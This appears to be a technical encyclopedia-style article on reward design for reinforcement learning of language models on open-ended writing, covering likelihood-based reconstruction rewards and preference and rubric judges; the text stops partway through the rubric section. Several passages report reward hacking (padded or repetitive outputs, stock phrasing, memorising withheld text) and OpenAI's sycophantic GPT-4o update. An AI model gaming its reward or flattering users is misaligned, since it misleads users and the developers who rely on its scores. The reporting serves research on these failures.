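# Reconstruction Rewards and Judge-Based Rewards for Training Language Models on Open-Ended Tasks

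## Training a language model on tasks with no checkable answer

Reconstruction rewards and judge-based rewards are two ways of scoring what a language model writes during training, on tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then adjust it to be useful. Much of this later work is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rating is called the reward, the model in training is the policy, and one output sampled from it is a rollout.

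In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute and fairly reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checking function gives a positive reward to a correct answer and zero to anything else. For a sum, the function compares the final number with a stored one. For code, it can run unit tests, which are short programs that call the code and check what it returns. Most writing has no such function. A reconstruction reward instead measures how well the policy's output predicts, recovers or matches a real text that the policy cannot see. A judge-based reward relies on another model's assessment of the output.

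### The next chapter of a novel

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a dataset built from 30 books published in 2024 or later, recent enough that the models it tested had probably not seen them. One task is to write chapter 15 of Liz Moore's novel *The God of the Woods*. For each chapter, the model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter, and a synopsis of the chapter to be written. The synopsis is on average 7.4% of the length of the chapter. One sentence of the synopsis for chapter 15 is "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." In the published book this happens over the telephone, and the narrator mentions that Carl had spoken to Peter maybe twice in his life. Another writer could have put the two men in a room together, and the chapter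 might have been just as good.

Exact matching would give a reward of 1 to a rollout identical to Moore's chapter and 0 to any other, so in practice every rollout would get 0. Rewarding partial overlap does not solve the problem. Gurung and Lapata measured overlap with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Chapters from four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 0.09 and 0.11 against the real ones, so they overlapped little with the real chapters and their scores barely differed. One version repeated itself badly, and human annotators strongly preferred each of the other three. Yet it had the highest Rouge-L precision (the share of its own words that fall in the shared sequence), at 0.308.

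Unit tests don't work either, because nobody knows how to write one for the quality of a chapter. A program, perhaps with a language model's help, could check that Carl learns about the missing boy, that the chapter stays under 5,000 words and that nobody's name changes halfway through, but a dull chapter could pass all of these checks. Gurung and Lapata call story "correctness" ill-defined, and their annotators, who worked in creative writing, reached only fair agreement about which of two chapters was better. Their judgements were not arbitrary, though, since in early trials they almost always preferred the real chapter to a generated one.

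### Likelihood, perplexity and imitation

A computer can calculate one thing about Moore's chapter exactly, which is how probable the chapter is under a given model. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. Take a text of four tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, each in light of the tokens before it. Multiplying them gives 1/256, and the natural logarithm of that is −5.55. Averaged over four tokens, with the sign flipped, this becomes 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. That last number is the perplexity:

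$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y$ is the text, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $\pi$ the model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better. Averaging matters for long texts because their total probability can be too small for a computer's ordinary number format to hold. At a perplexity of 10, a chapter of 2,000 tokens has a probability of $10^{-2000}$. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward sources, warns that a high likelihood under the model does not make a text correct.

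The most direct way to use likelihood is imitation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the log-likelihood of an existing answer to a prompt, token by token. Gurung and Lapata fine-tuned a model on 1,004 chapters from 22 novels, and it overfitted. Only 23.7% of the words in its chapters were distinct, compared with 32.7% before fine-tuning, and the estimated chance that an annotator would prefer its chapter to the untuned model's was 15%. That estimate rests on 20 judgements, and Gurung and Lapata expect that far more data would help, so the result doesn't show that imitation fails in general.

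Models now often write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. For a chapter, this might weigh the characters' motives and end in a plan. Published novels don't include their authors' reasoning, so a further difficulty is that SFT on the chapters has no reasoning to copy, however many novels are used. Reinforcement learning can do without examples of reasoning, but it needs a score for whatever the policy writes.

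### From scores to updates

Gurung and Lapata trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and that developers now use widely. It starts from one prompt, say the material for chapter 15, and several rollouts. Suppose the policy writes four and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into advantages:

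$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With $G=4$, the advantages come to −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the fourth rollout and lowers the probability of those in the other three, each in proportion to its advantage. Yang and colleagues write the general rule, which GRPO shares with its relatives, as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\right]$$

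where $q$ is the prompt, $a$ the rollout, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the expected reward. In the basic version every token of a rollout carries the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best chapter gets the same push as its finest one. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the policy wrote the rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. The older method, PPO, typically trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's own average instead and saves that cost.

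The advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between rewards in the group. Rewards of 0.502, 0.504, 0.504 and 0.510 produce the same four advantages as the rewards above. Small differences that are mostly noise can therefore change the policy as much as differences that reflect quality. If all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. Exact matching on novels would have this problem every time, because all four rollouts would get a reward of zero.

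The remaining component is the KL penalty, which penalizes moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a frozen reference model, usually the model from the start of reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token and multiplies it by 0.04. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.2, the penalty at that token is under 0.01. If the probability has gone from 0.001 to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.21. Small shifts in phrasing therefore add little to the penalty compared with phrases that the reference model would almost never have written.

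*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set the penalty's coefficient to zero. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, explains that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty so that the models would learn more. The lecture also says that such restraints are returning as models use more tools, now to keep the policy close to the distribution that produced its rollouts. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when the reward is for a correct final answer than when the reward is learned, because with a learned reward the penalty is meant to stop the policy from optimising the scorer's mistakes.

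### Two sources for the number

GRPO works the same way wherever the four rewards come from. One possible source is a text that the scorer can see but the policy cannot. Gurung and Lapata, for instance, reward a plan for the next chapter by how much it lowers the perplexity of the actual chapter. Another is a judge, either a preference model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers or a language model that applies a rubric of written criteria.

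The withheld text gives the score a reference point outside the policy, but Yang and colleagues observe that a single text may cover only part of what would have been acceptable. A judge can score the version of chapter 15 in which the two men meet in a room without comparing it with Moore's telephone call, but the score depends on how well the judge evaluates the writing. A score based on the perplexity of the withheld text also depends on a model, because perplexity is always computed under some model. Some methods score the policy against an answer written by another language model, which ties the policy to that model's habits. Arguments about the steadying effect of human writing do not automatically apply to such answers.

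### Reward hacking, drift and sycophancy

Both rewards are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for good work. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the work. The standard example is a policy that pads its answers because the judge favours length. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely strict. Across all policies that choose their outputs with some randomness, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can meet it only if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore provides no training signal.

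By that standard, rewards based on withheld texts and rewards from judges are both hackable, as is nearly any other reward a developer could compute. But the definition concerns what could happen to some pair of policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not show whether the policy that training produces will be good or bad. Experiments are needed to determine that. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses the related term over-optimisation for what happens when a model learns so much from one reward that its performance drops outside the situations it trained on.

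Drift is an unintended change in the policy's behaviour during training, whether or not it raises the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company linked the rise to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". During training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because rollouts containing these words went into later SFT data, and the next model learned to imitate them.

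Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the behaviour to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account is an early assessment and does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, which shows that user approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

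OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Developers now train models on advice and several other tasks with no checkable answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, covers reinforcement learning for creative writing and open-ended questions, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach for long research-style reports and medical questions. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), optimisation on open-ended writing without a reliable checker tends to produce the fluent, low-quality text that people call "AI slop". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company has replaced separate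 reward models that output only a number with a language model guided by rubrics. This judge is the policy network itself, which is trained to judge and write at the same time.

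## Rewards computed from withheld text

To build a reconstruction reward, a developer first chooses which text to withhold, such as a chapter, the end of an equation, a short exam answer or a few paragraphs from the middle of a book. The policy can then write a plan, a chain of thought or an attempt at the withheld text. In most versions, a model (often the policy or a frozen copy of it) computes a score, and a rule turns that score into a reward. The formulas are the same whether a novelist or another language model wrote the withheld text.

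### A plan for the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata call their reward VR-CLI, for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. The withheld text is the next chapter of a novel. The policy reads the story information, from a sketch of the whole plot to a synopsis of the chapter, reasons about it in writing and finishes with a detailed plan. A second model, the story generator, writes the chapter. It is a copy of the policy frozen at the start of training. The KL penalty needs the same frozen copy, so the reward adds little overhead to training.

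The generator doesn't write anything during training either. It reads the story information followed by the real chapter, and the program records the probability that it gives to each token of the chapter. This yields a perplexity without a plan, which never changes, so the program can compute it once in advance. For each rollout, the generator then reads the story information, the plan and the real chapter, which yields a second perplexity. The percentage improvement is

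$$I(x,y,a)=\left[1-\frac{\text{PPL}_{\pi^{\mathcal G}}(y\mid x,a)}{\text{PPL}_{\pi^{\mathcal G}}(y\mid x)}\right]\times 100$$

where $x$ is the story information, $a$ the plan, $y$ the real chapter and $\pi^{\mathcal G}$ the generator. Thresholds convert the improvement into a reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & I<0.05\\ 0.5 & 0.05\le I<1\\ 0.9 & 1\le I<2\\ 1 & I\ge 2\end{cases}$$

If the perplexity of chapter 15 is 12.00 without a plan and 11.82 with one, the ratio is 0.985, the improvement is 1.5%, and the plan receives a reward of 0.9. A plan that raised the perplexity to 12.06 would have an improvement of −0.5% and receive a reward of 0.

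An improvement of 1.5% makes a 2,000-token chapter as a whole about 13 trillion times more probable. The improvement per token is small because a plan has no bearing on most of the words in a chapter. In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026), a study of similar scores for technical papers, the typical token depends on fine surface detail, such as which synonym an author prefers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter policy's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. After training, the average improvement on unseen books ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

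Gurung and Lapata chose the thresholds partly for the early stage of training, when large improvements are rare and the policy would otherwise have little to learn from. The thresholds also limit GRPO's tendency to magnify small differences. Four plans with improvements of 1.1%, 1.3%, 1.6% and 1.9% all earn 0.9, so they cause no update. However, the reward jumps at each threshold. An improvement of 0.99% earns 0.5, while one of 1.01% earns 0.9. Above 2%, a further fall in perplexity does not increase the reward.

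The no-plan perplexity baseline matters under GRPO only because the thresholds use it to determine whether a plan counts as helpful at all. Without thresholds, the baseline would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, because every plan in a group shares it. The method assumes that plans which make the real chapter more likely also lead to better new chapters, and a small human evaluation supported this assumption.

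### The likelihood family

In most related methods, the policy writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and the program replaces that answer with the withheld one. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the boxed result at the end of a solution, feeds the edited text back to the current policy, and uses the log-likelihood of the correct result as the reward. A tokeniser can split the same characters differently depending on what follows, so replacing the answer can change the tokens just before it. To avoid this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, end the chain of thought just before the last bracket of the tag that opens the answer, because no token in standard vocabularies spans that point.

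*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) puts the main variants into one notation. These include the log-probability, its per-token average, VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues), JEPO from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the average probability used in *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues give an example of a three-token answer. The model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after chain of thought A, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after chain B. In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the chain of thought, $y^*$ the withheld answer and $G$ the number of rollouts in the group.

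| Reward | Formula | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert y^*\rvert}\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Plain probability (VeriFree) | $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{\lvert y^*\rvert}\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$ | 0.537 | 0.550 |
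| Multi-sample bound (JEPO) | $\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_i)$ | −3.97 for the pair | −3.97 for the pair |

The average log-probability is the negative logarithm of the perplexity, so it ranks outputs exactly as VR-CLI's raw measure does. Dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating a dataset. It doesn't change the ranking of chains for a single prompt, because they are all scored on the same answer.

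VeriFree's reward is the closest to exact matching. If the policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 after some chain of thought, then 30% of the answers sampled after that chain will match, so the average exact-match reward will be 0.3. VeriFree uses 0.3 directly as the reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected update unchanged when only one answer string is correct, and that it never increases the variance, because it removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

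Like exact matching, the method also penalizes correct answers written in a different form, which is exact matching's main fault. If the withheld answer is 8/5, a chain of thought that leads the policy to write 1.6 gets little credit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checkers, concludes that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model-based checkers but has the false negatives of exact match, and that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly.

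*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) has the policy write its own answer and sets the reward to the expected probability of the reference answer given the one it wrote. If the policy writes 1.6 and the reference is 8/5, the model should still give the reference a fairly high probability, so an equivalent answer can earn partial credit.

Yu and colleagues use the average token probability because a single unlikely token, which may be only a synonym, has a large effect on a product. Between chains A and B, the plain probability rises fivefold, while the average rises by about 2.5%. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the average-probability reward reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores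 above a randomly chosen wrong one. The review adds that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the withheld answer gets with no chain of thought, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Like VR-CLI's baseline, the subtraction alone would cancel out under GRPO. Combined with the clipping, it gives a reward of zero to every chain of thought that makes the answer less likely, no matter how much less likely.

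JEPO scores the group as a whole. The policy's overall probability of producing the answer is an average over all the chains of thought it might write, and Tang and colleagues want to raise the logarithm of that average. The ordinary log-probability reward instead raises the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. For chains A and B, the average of the logarithms is −4.26 and the logarithm of the average is −3.97. A chain that makes the answer almost impossible greatly lowers the average of the logarithms, but lowers the logarithm of the average only a little if other chains in the group succeed.

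JEPO credits each rollout with the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that rollout. Chain B gets −3.97 − (−5.07) = +1.10, and chain A gets −3.97 − (−3.46) = −0.51. Tang and colleagues found that using several samples generally worked better than using one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward when the model always picked its most likely token, and they judged the extra complexity unjustified in their setting.

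The choice between a probability and its logarithm had a clearer effect in their experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. When the model always chose its most likely token, it answered 44.2% of problems correctly after training with the probability reward and 43.3% with the log-probability reward. The perplexity of the correct answers was 7.14 with the probability reward and 2.21 with the log-probability reward. A probability reward barely changes when the chance of the correct answer drops from 0.01 to zero, but a log-probability reward falls enormously. Training on the logarithm therefore spread probability over more of the plausible answers. This lowered accuracy when the model sampled its answers at random, to 34.7% compared with 41.4% after training on plain probability.

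### Why long texts need a logarithm

The answers in those tests were short. Yu and colleagues describe VeriFree as using reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Consider instead an answer of 300 tokens, with a perplexity of 3.6 after one chain of thought and 3.5 after another. The second chain is better, but the plain probabilities are

$$3.6^{-300}\approx 1.3\times10^{-167}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.5^{-300}\approx 6\times10^{-164}$$

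Zhou and colleagues subtract the mean of the other rewards from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If the rewards are raw likelihoods, the resulting advantage is too small to change the policy. The two chains' log-likelihoods are about −384.3 and −375.8, so the better chain scores 8.5 higher, a difference large enough to use.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes only relative differences between rewards matter, but this doesn't make the plain probability a good reward. The 32-bit numbers common in training round anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, so both rewards become zero. Even with exact arithmetic, the second chain's reward would be more than 4,000 times the first's. In a larger group, the best chain would usually get nearly all the credit, and the rest would look equally bad.

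Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed this failure on long mathematical proofs. Training on plain probability left the Llama model's perplexity on the withheld proofs at its starting value of 3.62, while training on log-probability lowered it to 3.04. Average probability also lowered it, to 3.05, because a sum of token probabilities doesn't shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

### When the policy scores itself

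Tang and colleagues and Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the policy in training as the scorer, whereas Gurung and Lapata use a frozen copy. This changes what the policy learns. The expected log-probability reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear twice. Changing them changes which chains of thought the policy writes, and it also changes the score that a given chain receives. The product rule therefore produces two terms:

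$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes chains of thought with high scores more likely. The right-hand term is SFT on the withheld text, placed after the chain of thought the policy generated. If the policy generates no chain of thought, only the SFT term remains.

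With a frozen scorer $\pi_\phi$, the score of a given chain doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is only

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

VR-CLI never trains the policy to write Moore's sentences. Her chapter affects the policy only through one number per plan, which thresholds reduce to one of four values. A policy that scores itself can raise its reward by learning the withheld texts, even if its reasoning does not improve. In the proof experiments, the chain of thought shrank to about nine tokens and the final perplexity matched that of plain SFT.

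Zhou and colleagues object to the SFT term for another reason. Suppose a chain of thought concludes that seven apples remain, when the correct answer is six. The SFT term still trains the policy to write "6" after that reasoning, which teaches it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree also has an SFT term, but weights it by the probability of the correct answer, so a chain that leads to the wrong number gets little weight. JEPO weights the chains by their share of the group's total probability. For chains A and B, the weights are one sixth and five sixths, whereas the ordinary log-probability reward would weight them equally. Zhou and colleagues suggest that giving the SFT term a fixed weight may explain why earlier methods did worse than training with a verifier, but they did not test this separately.

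The SFT term is also optional. Yu and colleagues use the policy as the scorer but treat the score as a fixed number when they compute the update, so their gradient omits the term. Yang and colleagues describe a compromise called NOVER, in which the scorer is a proxy model synchronised with the policy. NOVER ranks the chains in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer and rewards them according to rank. It also rewards shorter chains, but only when they improve the perplexity as well. *OPERA* (2026) likewise compares perplexities only within a group, because some prompts have answers that are harder to predict whatever the policy writes.

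### Testing a separate scorer

A frozen scorer can't memorise the withheld text, but the policy can still learn to write things that raise its probabilities without predicting anything. Ranard built a test for this, using equations from recent physics and mathematics papers. A program cuts a displayed equation in the middle, and a model reads the preceding 10,000 characters and forecasts the rest. A separate scorer sees only the visible part of the equation and the forecast, and Ranard measures the likelihood lift:

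$$\text{lift}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p(Y\mid X,Z)}{p(Y\mid X)}$$

Here $X$ is what the scorer receives, $Z$ is the forecast, $Y$ is the hidden ending, $T$ is the length of $Y$ in tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns.

The scorer gets much less of the paper than the forecaster, so a model could earn a positive lift by copying useful notation from the paper into $Z$ without forecasting anything. To control for this, Ranard replaced the forecast with the same amount of text from just before the scorer's passage. Forecasts from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the small GPT-5.4 nano all beat this control on 1,363 equations, under two unrelated scorers. He then made the test harder by fine-tuning the scorer on prompts that contained only context, so that it predicted such papers better without a forecast. GPT-5.5 still beat the control, but GPT-5.4 nano no longer did, so some of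 the smaller model's lift may have come from adapting the scorer to the style of the papers. VR-CLI is less vulnerable to copying because its generator already has all the story information that the policy has. Ranard did no reinforcement learning, so his results don't show what a policy would learn to do after thousands of updates against the same scorer.

Ranard also found a problem with raw log-likelihood. When a forecast matched the real equation for several tokens, the scorer gave the forecast's next token a very high probability. If the paper's author had instead continued in different but equivalent notation, the real token got a tiny probability, and that one token could outweigh the rest of a good forecast. Ranard therefore counts any token's log-probability below −2 as −2, equivalent to a minimum probability of about 0.135. For a ten-token ending in which nine tokens have a probability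 of 0.8 and one has a probability of 0.0001, the raw average log-probability is −1.12 and the clipped average is −0.40. RLPR's average probability similarly limits the damage, because one token in an ending of n tokens can lower the average by at most 1/n.

### Putting removed paragraphs back in order

Some reconstruction tasks have an exactly checkable answer and need no scoring model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, remove between two and eight paragraphs from a long document and leave numbered gaps. They shuffle the paragraphs, label them with letters and show them to the policy, which reasons about the document and lists the letters in order. Strictly speaking, only the order is withheld. With $o$ as the policy's list, $g$ as the correct one and $K$ as the number of gaps, the reward is

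$$R(o,g)=\begin{cases}1 & o=g\\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}[o_i=g_i] & o \text{ uses every letter exactly once}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the correct order is B, A, D, C, then B, A, C, D earns 0.5 because two paragraphs are in the right gaps. B, A, D, D earns nothing, since it repeats one letter and omits another.

Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess is almost never exactly right. But a random valid list has one paragraph in its correct gap on average, for an average reward of about 0.125. This partial credit is a rough measure, because a policy that orders the paragraphs correctly except for moving the first to the end puts every paragraph in the wrong gap and earns zero. Xiao and colleagues also tried rewarding only perfect lists. This worked about as well as partial credit for a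 Llama model but much worse for a Qwen model, perhaps because perfect lists were too rare to keep training stable.

The main training set contained 14,000 books, scientific papers and code files, averaging about 49,000 tokens each, and the researchers increased the number of gaps as training went on. When they enlarged the set to 30,000 documents, the Qwen model gained nearly 10 points on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs. Gains on more realistic questions about long documents were moderate.

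There is no scoring model here whose mistakes the policy could exploit. But the task rewards reading, so a policy could become excellent at ordering a novelist's paragraphs without learning to write such paragraphs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention a related method, reinforcement pre-training, in which the model reasons at chosen points in a text and gets a reward for continuing it correctly for a few tokens. This does reward writing, but only a few tokens at a time. Overlap metrics such as BLEU also need no scoring model and can score a whole answer, but they measure only how much wording it shares with a reference text.

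### Confidence rewards

Some rewards use similar formulas but have no withheld text. A confidence reward is the log-likelihood of the policy's own output, either under the policy or under a frozen model. The two kinds are easy to confuse on paper:

$$\text{reconstruction: }\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\qquad\qquad\text{confidence: }\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

In a reconstruction reward, $y^*$ is fixed before the policy writes anything, so the policy can't swap it for an easier text, whereas it can raise a confidence reward by writing a more predictable $y$.

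Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, show that this kind of reward pushes a writing policy towards stock phrases and repeated templates, a tendency they call triviality bias. Their scorer is a model fine-tuned on good writing. If it gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, a policy that picks words with those probabilities earns −1.08 on average, while one that always picks the most likely word earns −0.92. The expected reward of any mixture is an average of the rewards of its words, so it can't exceed the reward of the best single word. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for a single step is therefore deterministic.

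Freezing the scorer doesn't stop the policy from exploiting it. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded the average log-likelihood of a response under the frozen starting model, and the policy learned to repeat phrases. They then rewarded likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model answered each request once with its formatting constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers set the limits. A response that met at least one constraint got a small bonus if its likelihood fell within the range. A response above the upper limit got no reward, even if it met every constraint. Averaged over five model set-ups, response quality was 4.51 out of 10 before training, 4.59 after training with this reward, and 2.96 after training with a reward that covered only the constraints.

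Wang and colleagues keep the confidence reward but add a correction to it:

$$r_t=\log\pi_s+k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

Here $\pi_s$ is a token's probability after fine-tuning on good writing, $\pi_b$ is its probability before, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The last factor is large for tokens that fine-tuning made much more likely, and the factor in brackets removes the correction for tokens that are almost certain anyway. For example, if fine-tuning raises the probability of an obvious word from 0.85 to 0.9 and that of a less obvious word from 0.05 to 0.2, the confidence reward alone is 1.50 higher for the obvious word. With the correction and both constants set to 1, the difference is only about 0.40.

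The uncorrected reward did little harm in these experiments. On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, it raised a fine-tuned model's score from 83.1 to 84.5, and the corrected version reached 86.3. On a test of creative text generation, the uncorrected reward lowered the score from 85.8 to 84.7. Language models scored both tests. The runs still used reference texts, because Wang and colleagues added a real text from the dataset to each group of rollouts. A real text that scores well raises the group's average and so lowers every rollout's advantage.

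## Rewards from preference models and rubric judges

A reconstruction reward needs a suitable text to withhold for every prompt, and many prompts have none. For example, nobody has published the right reply to a particular person's question about a rash. A judge, whether a preference reward model or a language model with a rubric, can assign a reward from the prompt and response alone.

### Turning choices into scores

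Raters who compare two answers show which one they prefer, but training needs a number for each answer on its own. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Lambert sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and the chance that it beats item $j$ is its share of their combined strength. Writing the strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number:

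$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If one answer scores 1 higher than another, the formula gives it a $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small output layer that produces one number after the model has read a prompt and a response. They then minimise

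$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ from the last step above. If the model scores the preferred response 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the push to correct the two scores is almost three times as strong. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

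The preference model's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt wouldn't change any of the predicted preference probabilities, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the group's mean score.

The formula also assumes that all raters share one ranking and depart from it only by chance. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the score gap is about 1, whether all of them were nearly indifferent or two groups disagreed strongly. Tastes that most raters share, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, affect the score as if they were judgments of quality.

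A language model can make the choices instead of people, but the resulting preferences depend heavily on how the developer arranges the judging. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, used several models in sequence to judge Chinese greetings. One retrieved good examples, one argued for the greeting, one argued against it, one gave a verdict and one reviewed the verdict. On 2,000 greetings that the researchers had labelled good or bad according to user engagement, the system was right 87.6% of the time. It accepted only 7.4% of the good greetings when the researchers removed the model that argued for the greeting, and removing the one that argued against it made the system accept all the good greetings and nearly all the bad ones.

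### Criteria and weights

A preference model's standards are buried in its parameters. A rubric puts them in writing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave what has become the standard formulation. Each prompt $x$ has its own list of $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$, and a judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as 1 if the response $\hat y$ meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

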